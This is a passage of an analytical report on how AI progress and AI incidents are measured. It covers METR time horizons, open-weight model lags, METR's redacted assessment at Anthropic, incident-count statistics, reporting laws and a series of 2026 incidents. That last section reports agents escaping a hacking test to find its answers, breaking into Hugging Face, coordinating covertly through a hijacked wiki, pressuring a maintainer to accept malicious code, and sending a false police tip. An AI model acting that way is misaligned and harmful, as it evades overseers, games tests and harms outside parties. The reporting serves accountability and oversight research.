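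The error bars are wide mainly because METR has few long tasks. In January 2026 it increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. If a model succeeds at about half of 31 eight-hour tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is roughly 32% to 68%. On a curve as steep as the one in the table, that corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 4 to 17 hours. With 14 tasks, the range would be about 2.5 to 26 hours.

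METR's published intervals can be just as wide. In November 2025 it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at four hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from one hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. A rival model with an estimated horizon of six hours would have ranked higher on METR's chart, but the data could not have shown that it was better.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimated pace of progress. METR had previously estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. After the January update, which also removed flawed tasks, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Some of the difference may come from newer models rather than the change in tasks.

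### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but people can use a closed one only through its developer or a partner. If the trackers' measures agreed, they would show the best open-weight models behind the best closed ones by similar amounts.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis to find when a closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

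Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate estimates for several subjects, and Mozilla calculated one from METR's data. Two government bodies have also published estimates. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and CAISI (2026) covers the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested that model and another from China, GLM-5.2, for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

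| Source | Date in 2026 | Subject | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | Several subjects combined | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Several subjects combined | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | METR's tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
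| Raschka | December | Several subjects combined | 3 months |

The estimated lags are all months rather than years, but the longest is more than twice the shortest. The estimates differ partly because they cover different models. CAISI's figure is for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone, while Epoch AI's figure for the same month is an average for the most capable open-weight models since January. Raschka's is for a model that came out half a year later.

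How far a model is behind also depends on the skill being measured. Epoch AI's October estimate for cybersecurity and Raschka's general estimate can both be right, because a model can be three months behind overall and six months behind in cybersecurity.

Another possible reason is that developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Training on published questions would produce this pattern if it helped open-weight models more than closed ones, but the private benchmarks may also have tested different skills.

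Converting scores into months introduces further differences. Mozilla found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long and that their horizons doubled every 5.5 months. The lag is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings:

5.5 × log₂(1.74) = 4.4 months

If the horizons of closed models doubled every 3.6 months instead, the same difference in ability would be a lag of only 2.9 months. A lag can also grow without new test results. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because 29 days had passed.

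### Government tests of Kimi K3

An earlier version of Kimi did much better in a public vote than in a government test. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in LMArena's ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of websites that users see). UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the same model performed "significantly below" the newest leading models.

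In one of the agencies' exercises, a model had to break into a simulated company network through a long series of steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, according to TechInformed, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 got through about 60% as many steps as the American models, but the later steps are harder, so it did less than 60% of the work. The agencies still judged Kimi K3 able to attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once it had access to the network.

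Long exercises tend to show a larger gap than short ones. AISI, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), noted that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on a long exercise than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. A model can do well on separate hacking problems but fail when it has to combine the same skills over many steps.

Government results also depend on the test setup. AISI acknowledges that its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly. For example, a model that needs more computation than the test allows will score too low. Governments are also not neutral about every result, since CAISI compares American models with those of a rival country. There is no evidence that this affected its figures, and joint tests with a British agency reduce the concern.

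These agencies also test safeguards, which don't affect most capability rankings. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. It added that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Testing a released model shows how capable it is, but not how the company made it or how much AI helped make it. To study this, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held some 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

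METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

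Readers cannot check much of this. They can see the 1.9 but have to trust METR about the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down, the kinds of evidence that could separate AI's contribution from other causes.

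The assessment still revealed details that outsiders could not have found. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in a private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. According to METR, one of the indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

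Even METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and improving capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

### Money and access

METR took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. On its website, METR also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners and says these companies have provided access and free usage. A tracker that depends on such support has a reason to avoid offending the companies. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict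 had reviewed the person's work.

SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep, and personal ties that would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

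METR has criticised Anthropic despite these ties. Earlier in 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it found fault with the small sample and wording of a staff survey (METR, 2026). But this doesn't answer the objection about authority, because METR can criticise only what Anthropic lets it see.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. The company argues that it can't publish some information because it is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers, so evaluators should examine that information and report their reasoned conclusions. It also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company.

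In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues against relying on private judgement. She says there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. An accountant can apply agreed rules to private books, but AI evaluators are still working out the rules, and other researchers can't help improve them without seeing the evidence.

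How much a company redacts therefore matters as much as its right to redact. Lucas Sato of METR said that the redactions in its earlier report on GPT-5 did not affect the conclusions and covered details such as longer extracts of the model's reasoning. The redactions in the Anthropic assessment, by contrast, removed most of the best evidence.

Other trackers have financial ties to the developers they rate. LMArena sells evaluation services to AI companies, including some on its leaderboard. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that it should have been more open and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.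 Outsiders could not verify that promise, but Epoch AI could test OpenAI's models on problems it had kept from the company.

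## When counts are read as trends

A benchmark score has a known denominator, the number of questions on the test. A count of AI incidents has none, so a rising count is not enough to show that AI systems are becoming more harmful. The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × reporting probability

Exposure is how much opportunity there is for harm, such as the number of appointments at which a doctor uses an AI scribe. In this invented example, a tracker's count doubles for four reasons.

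| What changes | Appointments | Harmful errors | Reporting probability | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 1 million | 200 (1 in 5,000) | 5% | 10 |
| Doctors use scribes more | 2 million | 400 (1 in 5,000) | 5% | 20 |
| Scribes make more errors | 1 million | 400 (1 in 2,500) | 5% | 20 |
| People report more errors | 1 million | 200 (1 in 5,000) | 10% | 20 |
| Use triples, error rate halves, reporting rises by a third | 3 million | 300 (1 in 10,000) | 6.7% | 20 |

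The scribes became more error-prone in only one of these cases. In the last row, they became twice as reliable, but wider use and better reporting hid the improvement.

Duplicates like AIM's can also raise a count, and a change in editors' working hours can alter the reporting probability.

### Estimating harm per conversation

Mengesha and colleagues borrow a remedy from epidemiology. They define a narrow question, estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods, and sort the result into one of four categories:

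| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising |
| Receding | Falling | Falling |

A question is Unclassifiable if the direction of either trend can't be established. The categories don't describe total harm, which can grow under Mitigating if exposure rises fast enough.

Their main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to know in how many of these a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. No public source has the figure, so they built an estimate in three steps:

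1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, about 18% of them in the US. Adjusting for ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic gives 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.
2. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the same share applies to every month and every chatbot, there were about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
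3. From OpenAI's tests, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT's default model responded badly in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harmful conversations rose 1.7-fold, but relevant conversations tripled, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%, which makes the trend Mitigating.

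The researchers also simulated how errors in their estimates could change the category. As a rough guess, they let each harm estimate be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Mitigating received 59% of the weight, Unclassifiable 32% and Escalating 10%. On these assumptions, the probability that the harmful share fell is over 80%. Mitigating's weight is lower than that because the method moves weight to Unclassifiable when many simulations point the other way. The weight also depends heavily on the guessed factors. If the harm factor were also 1.5, Mitigating would get nearly 80%.

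The direction of the trend depends mainly on OpenAI's tests of its own models. The researchers calculated harmful conversations as a percentage of relevant ones, so a mistake in the number of users affects both counts and largely cancels out. OpenAI published some results only as charts or relative changes, which the researchers had to convert into percentages. The tests also used conversations that OpenAI considered challenging. If ordinary conversations go wrong less often, both yearly totals of harmful conversations are too high, although the harmful share may still have fallen. But models can respond worse as a conversation gets longer, and some of the suicides in the news followed thousands of messages.

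Another assumption is that OpenAI's figures represent all chatbots. Roughly a third of chatbot traffic in 2025 went to other companies. If their chatbots had continued to respond badly 60% of the time, the overall share of bad responses would have fallen to about 42% instead of 33%, and there would have been about 5 million harmful conversations. The trend would still be Mitigating, but the improvement would be smaller. Conditions could also have worsened for teenagers, who feature in most of the best-known suicide cases. Many teenagers use character chatbots, which tend to agree with the user and may not have improved as ChatGPT did.

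Annual totals also hide a decline within 2025. Based on the paper's inputs, harmful conversations reached roughly 150,000 a week in July and fell to about 30,000 a week in December, close to the January 2024 level. Someone who saw only the annual totals would conclude that harm was still growing at the end of the year.

By contrast, AIID's individual cases tripled from two in 2024 to six in 2025. If the estimates above are right, this implies the reporting probability rose about 1.8-fold, perhaps because lawsuits drew journalists to the subject. But with so few cases, chance could also explain the increase.

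The same method gives a firmer result for driverless cars, because US companies must report certain crashes to the road-safety regulator. The companies reported 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The weakest input is the 2025 mileage, which the researchers scaled up from figures for Waymo, the largest operator. They averaged two estimates of Waymo's share, 49% and 68%. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 using only the 49% estimate and about 7.5 using only the 68% estimate, both below the 2024 rate.

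Three other questions were Unclassifiable: cyberattacks on large financial firms, deepfake investment scams, and wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors. In the cyberattack data, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose by 40%. The researchers attribute the fall to noise and to changes in which organisations contributed data. Exposure is also unknown, because attackers don't announce their attempts and many failed attacks go unreported.

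### Why Danish bird records missed declines

Researchers can rarely compare a trend in volunteers' records with the real trend. Kamp and colleagues (2016) did so for 103 Danish bird species, in a study that Heldbjerg (2017) reprints in *Citizen Science Based Bird Population Studies*. They used two sets of records from 1986 to 2013, both collected mainly by amateur birdwatchers.

One set came from a structured survey. Each observer returned to the same 10 to 20 points every spring and counted every bird seen or heard in five minutes. The other came from a website where people could enter any sighting, from any place, after a visit of any length. It held more than 12 million records, but the trends it produced were far too optimistic:

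| Trend, 1986–2013 | Species in the structured survey | Species in the website's records |
|---|---|---|
| Declining | 60 | 20 |
| Increasing | 26 | 49 |
| Stable or unclear | 17 | 34 |

The two sources agreed on the direction of the trend for fewer than half the species. Most species that were declining in the survey appeared stable or increasing in the website's records. When the website's records did show a decline, the survey usually showed one too.

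The website's data showed only whether people had recorded a species, not how many birds they saw, so Kamp and colleagues tested whether this missing detail was the problem. When they removed the counts from the structured survey too, 82.5% of its trends kept the same direction. They also tried 27 ways of filtering the website's records, such as keeping only long lists from frequently visited sites, but stricter filters made the agreement worse.

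The most likely remaining explanation is that people changed what they chose to record. Until 2012, the website did not distinguish a complete list from a few highlights. Its trends were wrong for the blackbird, chaffinch and skylark, each with more than a million birds in Denmark, and birdwatchers may not bother to list birds that common. If the number of skylarks fell by 30% while the share of birdwatchers who list the skylarks they see rose from 40% to 60%, skylark records per visit would rise by 5%.

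Volunteers' records show trends more reliably when they include information on effort or concern a conspicuous species. *Robustness of simple avian population trend models for semi-structured citizen science data* adjusted British birdwatchers' lists for the effort behind each one. Year-to-year changes were positively correlated with those in a structured survey for 90 of 141 species, although this is an easier test than getting the long-term direction right. *Can bird abundance declines be detected by citizen science* found that two British volunteer schemes detected the marked decline of the cuckoo, which is particularly easy to record. A review, *Do Big Unstructured Biodiversity Data Mean More Knowledge?*, concludes that opportunistic records have failed to reveal long-term declines unless researchers corrected for recording habits and checked the results against reliable surveys.

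People notice fatal driverless-car crashes and usually report them. They are less likely to report everyday chatbot errors, so AIID's count of these errors could fall even as they become more common.

### How reports and the press use incident counts

The best-known chart of AI incidents, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, shows AIID's annual count rising 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. A second chart shows AIM's monthly count peaking at 435 in January 2026. Stanford HAI describes "a consistent and sharp increase in reported AI incidents" in both databases, which is accurate because it refers only to reported incidents. Stanford HAI also warns that AIID leans towards English-language media and highly visible events, but it doesn't adjust either count for how much people used AI.

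Some readers of the report went further. CloudTweaks' *Stanford 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) asserts that the curve "is not an artefact of expanded media attention" and attributes it to the scale of deployment. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* says the rise reflects AI's broader presence in the real world. Wider use probably explains part of the rise, but the counts cannot show how much. If AI use had tripled in 2025, as the estimated number of self-harm conversations did, a 55% rise in recorded incidents would mean recorded incidents per use had fallen by about half. That could be because AI caused less harm per use, because people reported a smaller share of the harm, or both.

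The AI Index also includes a survey that measures the share of participating organisations reporting AI incidents, which was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that reported any, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that incidents became more frequent at some organisations without spreading to a larger share of them. The survey depends on what managers knew and what they counted as an incident, and it would miss many harms to the public.

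The latest year in these charts is usually the least complete, because AIID's editors keep adding incidents from earlier years. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republished AIID's counts from an earlier AI Index, warns that past totals keep changing. A chart drawn soon after a year ends may understate the latest rise.

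*Underwriting the Agent Economy* tries to adjust for use. Its incident index combines AIID's entries on generative AI, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on matters such as banned accounts. Its usage index combines user numbers, messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on models. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents rose 3.8-fold and usage 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

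The size of the fall depends greatly on the data. AIID's entries roughly doubled while business spending on models grew 25-fold, a fall of 91% in incidents per dollar. The only comparison within a single company, which uses OpenAI's moderation figures and the number of ChatGPT messages, shows a fall of just 12.5%, although it covers one year instead of two. OpenAI may have found more violations because it looked harder, which would hide some improvement. If under-reporting to AIID is growing, as the researchers suspect, part of the apparent improvement in its data would be a drop in reporting.

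The researchers recalculated the ratio without one or two of the data series at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. It rose sharply in the one version that left out both AIID and the lawsuits, partly because the companies' figures for 2023 are incomplete. The fall therefore does not depend on any single series, but it could still reflect a bias that several series share. For example, news coverage and lawsuits could both lag behind rapidly growing use. The ratio also does not account for severity, and the researchers argue in the same paper that the worst incidents are becoming more costly.

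Other researchers avoid some of these problems by using shares instead of totals. Allmendinger and colleagues calculated the share of cases in which a company's filings mentioned an incident's type of risk neither before nor after the incident. This share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. If journalists had reported twice as many incidents of every kind, the share would have stayed the same.

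The share of incidents that companies omitted can still change if the mix of incidents changes, because companies omitted a far larger share of harms to society (98%) than of system failures (33%). If the database went from equal numbers of each to four system failures for every harm to society, the combined share would fall from 66% to 46% without any change in what companies disclosed. But the share also fell among system failures alone, from 61% in 2016–2019 to 19% in 2024–2026, which is much better evidence that companies began to disclose more. For harms to society, it barely moved, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

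The OECD comments on AIM's website that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". Suppose AIM finds 100 incidents among 2,000 AI news events in one year and 300 among 10,000 in the next. The share falls from 5% to 3%, although the number of incidents triples. The OECD's remark shows that coverage of incidents grew more slowly than coverage of AI in general, so growing media interest in AI could account for the rise in AIM's count. It doesn't show that AI became safer, because the number of news stories about AI doesn't measure how much people use it. More stories about AI companies' stock prices, for example, would lower the percentage even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

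### When to trust a trend

A tracker that misses nearly all incidents can still show the right trend if it misses the same proportion each year. If incidents rise from 2,000 to 3,000 and the tracker always records 5% of them, its count rises from 100 to 150, which is the correct 50% increase. If the share it records falls from 5% to 3.3% over the same period, its count stays at about 100 and does not show the increase.

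To keep that proportion steady, a tracker needs to use the same definitions, sources and software from year to year, with a known amount of effort. AIID could imitate the Danish bird survey by having an editor search the same newspapers and court records for the same number of hours each quarter, and count those incidents separately from everything else. This dataset would be smaller, but changes in it would be much easier to interpret. The tracker would still need an occasional check against a source that doesn't depend on news, because journalists' interest in AI failures might change.

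An analyst also needs a measure of use, such as miles driven or conversations held, to learn whether AI has become more harmful per use. The Loss of Control Observatory reported a 4.9-fold rise without such a measure.

When these conditions are missing, an analyst can still estimate how much reporting would have to change to explain a trend. Reporting alone could explain the whole fall in the driverless-car crash rate only if companies had become about 40% less likely to report a crash in 2025, despite their legal duty to do so. By contrast, an increase in the reporting probability from 2% to 3.1% would be enough to explain AIID's 55% rise, and a few more hours of searching each week might achieve that.

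## Independent records beside official ones

Driverless-car companies in the US report crashes because a regulator orders them to. Lawmakers have created similar reporting requirements for some other AI incidents, but the thresholds for reporting are high and the public sees little of what companies report. A series of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 showed how much these requirements reveal and how much depends on companies, victims and outside researchers.

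### What companies must report

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 to 15 days | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days | January 2026 |
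| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Both EU articles concern "serious incidents", which involve death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 55, reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

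A voluntary code of practice defines "without undue delay" in days. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The AI Office does not have to publish these reports.

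Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the chapter that determines which systems are high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page still shows a start date of 2 August 2026, but the article has little to apply to until the new dates. The law firm Pinsent Masons therefore counts incident reporting among the delayed duties.

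California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Most categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Catastrophic risks are those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The law also covers dangerous deception by a model, but not during a test designed to provoke it. Lawmakers amended an earlier, broader version to limit some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to a California Assembly analysis.

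New York defines catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A report there needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

California and New York also accept reports from the public. California's portal, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, keeps submissions confidential. From 2027, the state must publish an annual summary of incidents, using only anonymous, aggregated information. New York's new AI office must also publish annual reports.

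Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. A July 2026 note by Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

There is no comparable federal law, but in October 2026 a White House task force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published the day after the task force's first formal meeting. The guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody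 outside the company. Developers can also report near misses, which most of California's categories exclude. These reports go to the agencies, not to the public.

### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI's models had escaped from an internal hacking test and searched for the test's answers. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, gives a chronology. Hugging Face's own reconstruction, published on 27 July, showed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

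OpenAI then let METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigate. They reported that about 1,200 agents had found a secret message board inside OpenAI's systems and 700 had joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. But OpenAI limited their investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

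Anthropic found similar incidents when it reviewed the records of 141,006 past test runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment. The models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and the earliest case dated from April. At that rate of about one run in 23,500, an outside auditor who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

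On 4 August, the UK government's AISI made the next disclosure, reporting 17 unsanctioned actions by agents in its own tests, 15 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. IST considers this report more comprehensive than the companies' disclosures.

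Outsiders discovered the next case. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported for Reuters on 4 September that agents had turned DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, into a message board. OpenAI had known for weeks but not told the public. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the messages in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*. OpenAI said it had acted in good faith and denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

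The agents made more than 15,000 edits. The first successful one was on 24 May, according to the technology site tbreak, which cites the researchers' report. Accounts differ on when anyone noticed. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that nobody noticed until late August, but SiliconANGLE describes a moderator who discovered the messages in June and started deleting them. If the second account is right, a person with no connection to AI safety detected the incident more than two months before it became public. The incident would then have passed the first of the six filters, detection, and stalled at attribution or disclosure.

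Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that other volunteers joined the search within hours of the Reuters story. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18 more sites that the agents had used between May and July. On 11 September, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May.

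OpenAI created a page for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. The page listed 19 incidents by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The four newest entries described events in June, three of which OpenAI did not discover until August or September. In one of the four, a model bypassed access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

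Anthropic disclosed more cases in October. A model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website. Another had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

| Incident | First noticed by | First published by | Time from event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July | Days to weeks |
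| Three intrusions by Claude models | Anthropic | Anthropic, 30 July | At least three months for the earliest |
| German wiki | A site moderator, by one account | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September | 103 days from the first successful edit |
| RubyGems | Unclear | Outside researchers, 11 September | About four months |
| OpenAI's four June incidents | OpenAI | OpenAI, October | About four months |
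| False police tip | Anthropic | Anthropic, October | Two to three months |

The victim in the incident that became public fastest was an AI company with strong defences. The incident involving the wiki, which had no security team, took more than three months to become public.

### What the law and the trackers contributed

Reporting laws brought none of these incidents to public attention. Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. According to Mission Local, the law did not cover the wiki or the cases at Anthropic and Meta either. New York's law had not yet taken effect.

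OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face hack but had not filed reports on RubyGems or the wiki by 18 September, when Euractiv published *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The headline suggests that OpenAI broke the rules, but the article notes that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

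In October, the Commission revealed that the AI Office had sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It had found that the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). One difficulty is that at least one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and the Act does not cover every unreleased model.

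Legal deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident. Anthropic's model sent the false police tip in July, but the company didn't detect it until late September and told the police in early October. Even a 72-hour deadline would have left most of that delay in place, because the two months before detection would not have counted. People outside the company who search for incidents can shorten the time before discovery, which the law does not limit.

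Investigators found the wiki messages. The incident databases AIID and AIM mainly collect what others have published, so they could hardly have found these cases first, but AIM's later record was also inaccurate. It added two entries about the wiki on 4 September, the day of the Reuters story. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the takeover to spring 2024, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023. A third entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), followed two days later and combines the wiki takeover with the Hugging Face attack. A timeline based on the dates in these summaries would show rogue agents up to three years before they appeared.

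### The COVID Tracking Project

In early March 2020, the US government did not publish complete figures on coronavirus testing. Robinson Meyer and Alexis Madrigal, journalists at *The Atlantic*, asked the states and could confirm that only 1,895 people had been tested. That week, federal officials were promising capacity for about a million tests. Meyer and Madrigal combined their spreadsheet with one by the data scientist Jeff Hammerbacher and recruited volunteers.

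For the next year, the COVID Tracking Project published daily figures for tests, cases, hospital patients and deaths for the 50 states, Washington DC and five territories. Volunteers copied the numbers from official websites, saved screenshots and checked each other's entries. They also recorded how each state defined its figures, since one state might count people tested while another counted tests.

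The project was useful even after the government began publishing its own data. In May 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) released testing figures for each state, and the journalists compared them with the figures the states had published. The CDC reported more than 900,000 tests for Florida, while the state reported about 700,000. *The Atlantic* also revealed that the CDC was mixing tests for current infection with antibody tests, which detect past infection. Combining them made the country's capacity to find infected people look larger than it was.

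The volunteers stopped collecting data on 7 March 2021. They had announced the date about a month earlier, explaining that federal data had improved and that public health agencies should do the work.

However, the project depended on the same state health departments that supplied the federal government, so it could catch errors in how the CDC combined the figures but not deaths that the states had missed. By the end of 2020 it had counted roughly 340,000 deaths, while death certificates eventually showed about 385,000 involving COVID-19 that year. Part of the gap arose because states often took weeks to report a death, but comparing state and federal totals could not have revealed the gap.

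AI trackers face a harder task because a company that has had no incidents looks the same from outside as one that has not disclosed its incidents. The COVID volunteers knew which 56 places to check each day, so a missing report was obvious.

### Crash reports and volunteer lists of Tesla deaths

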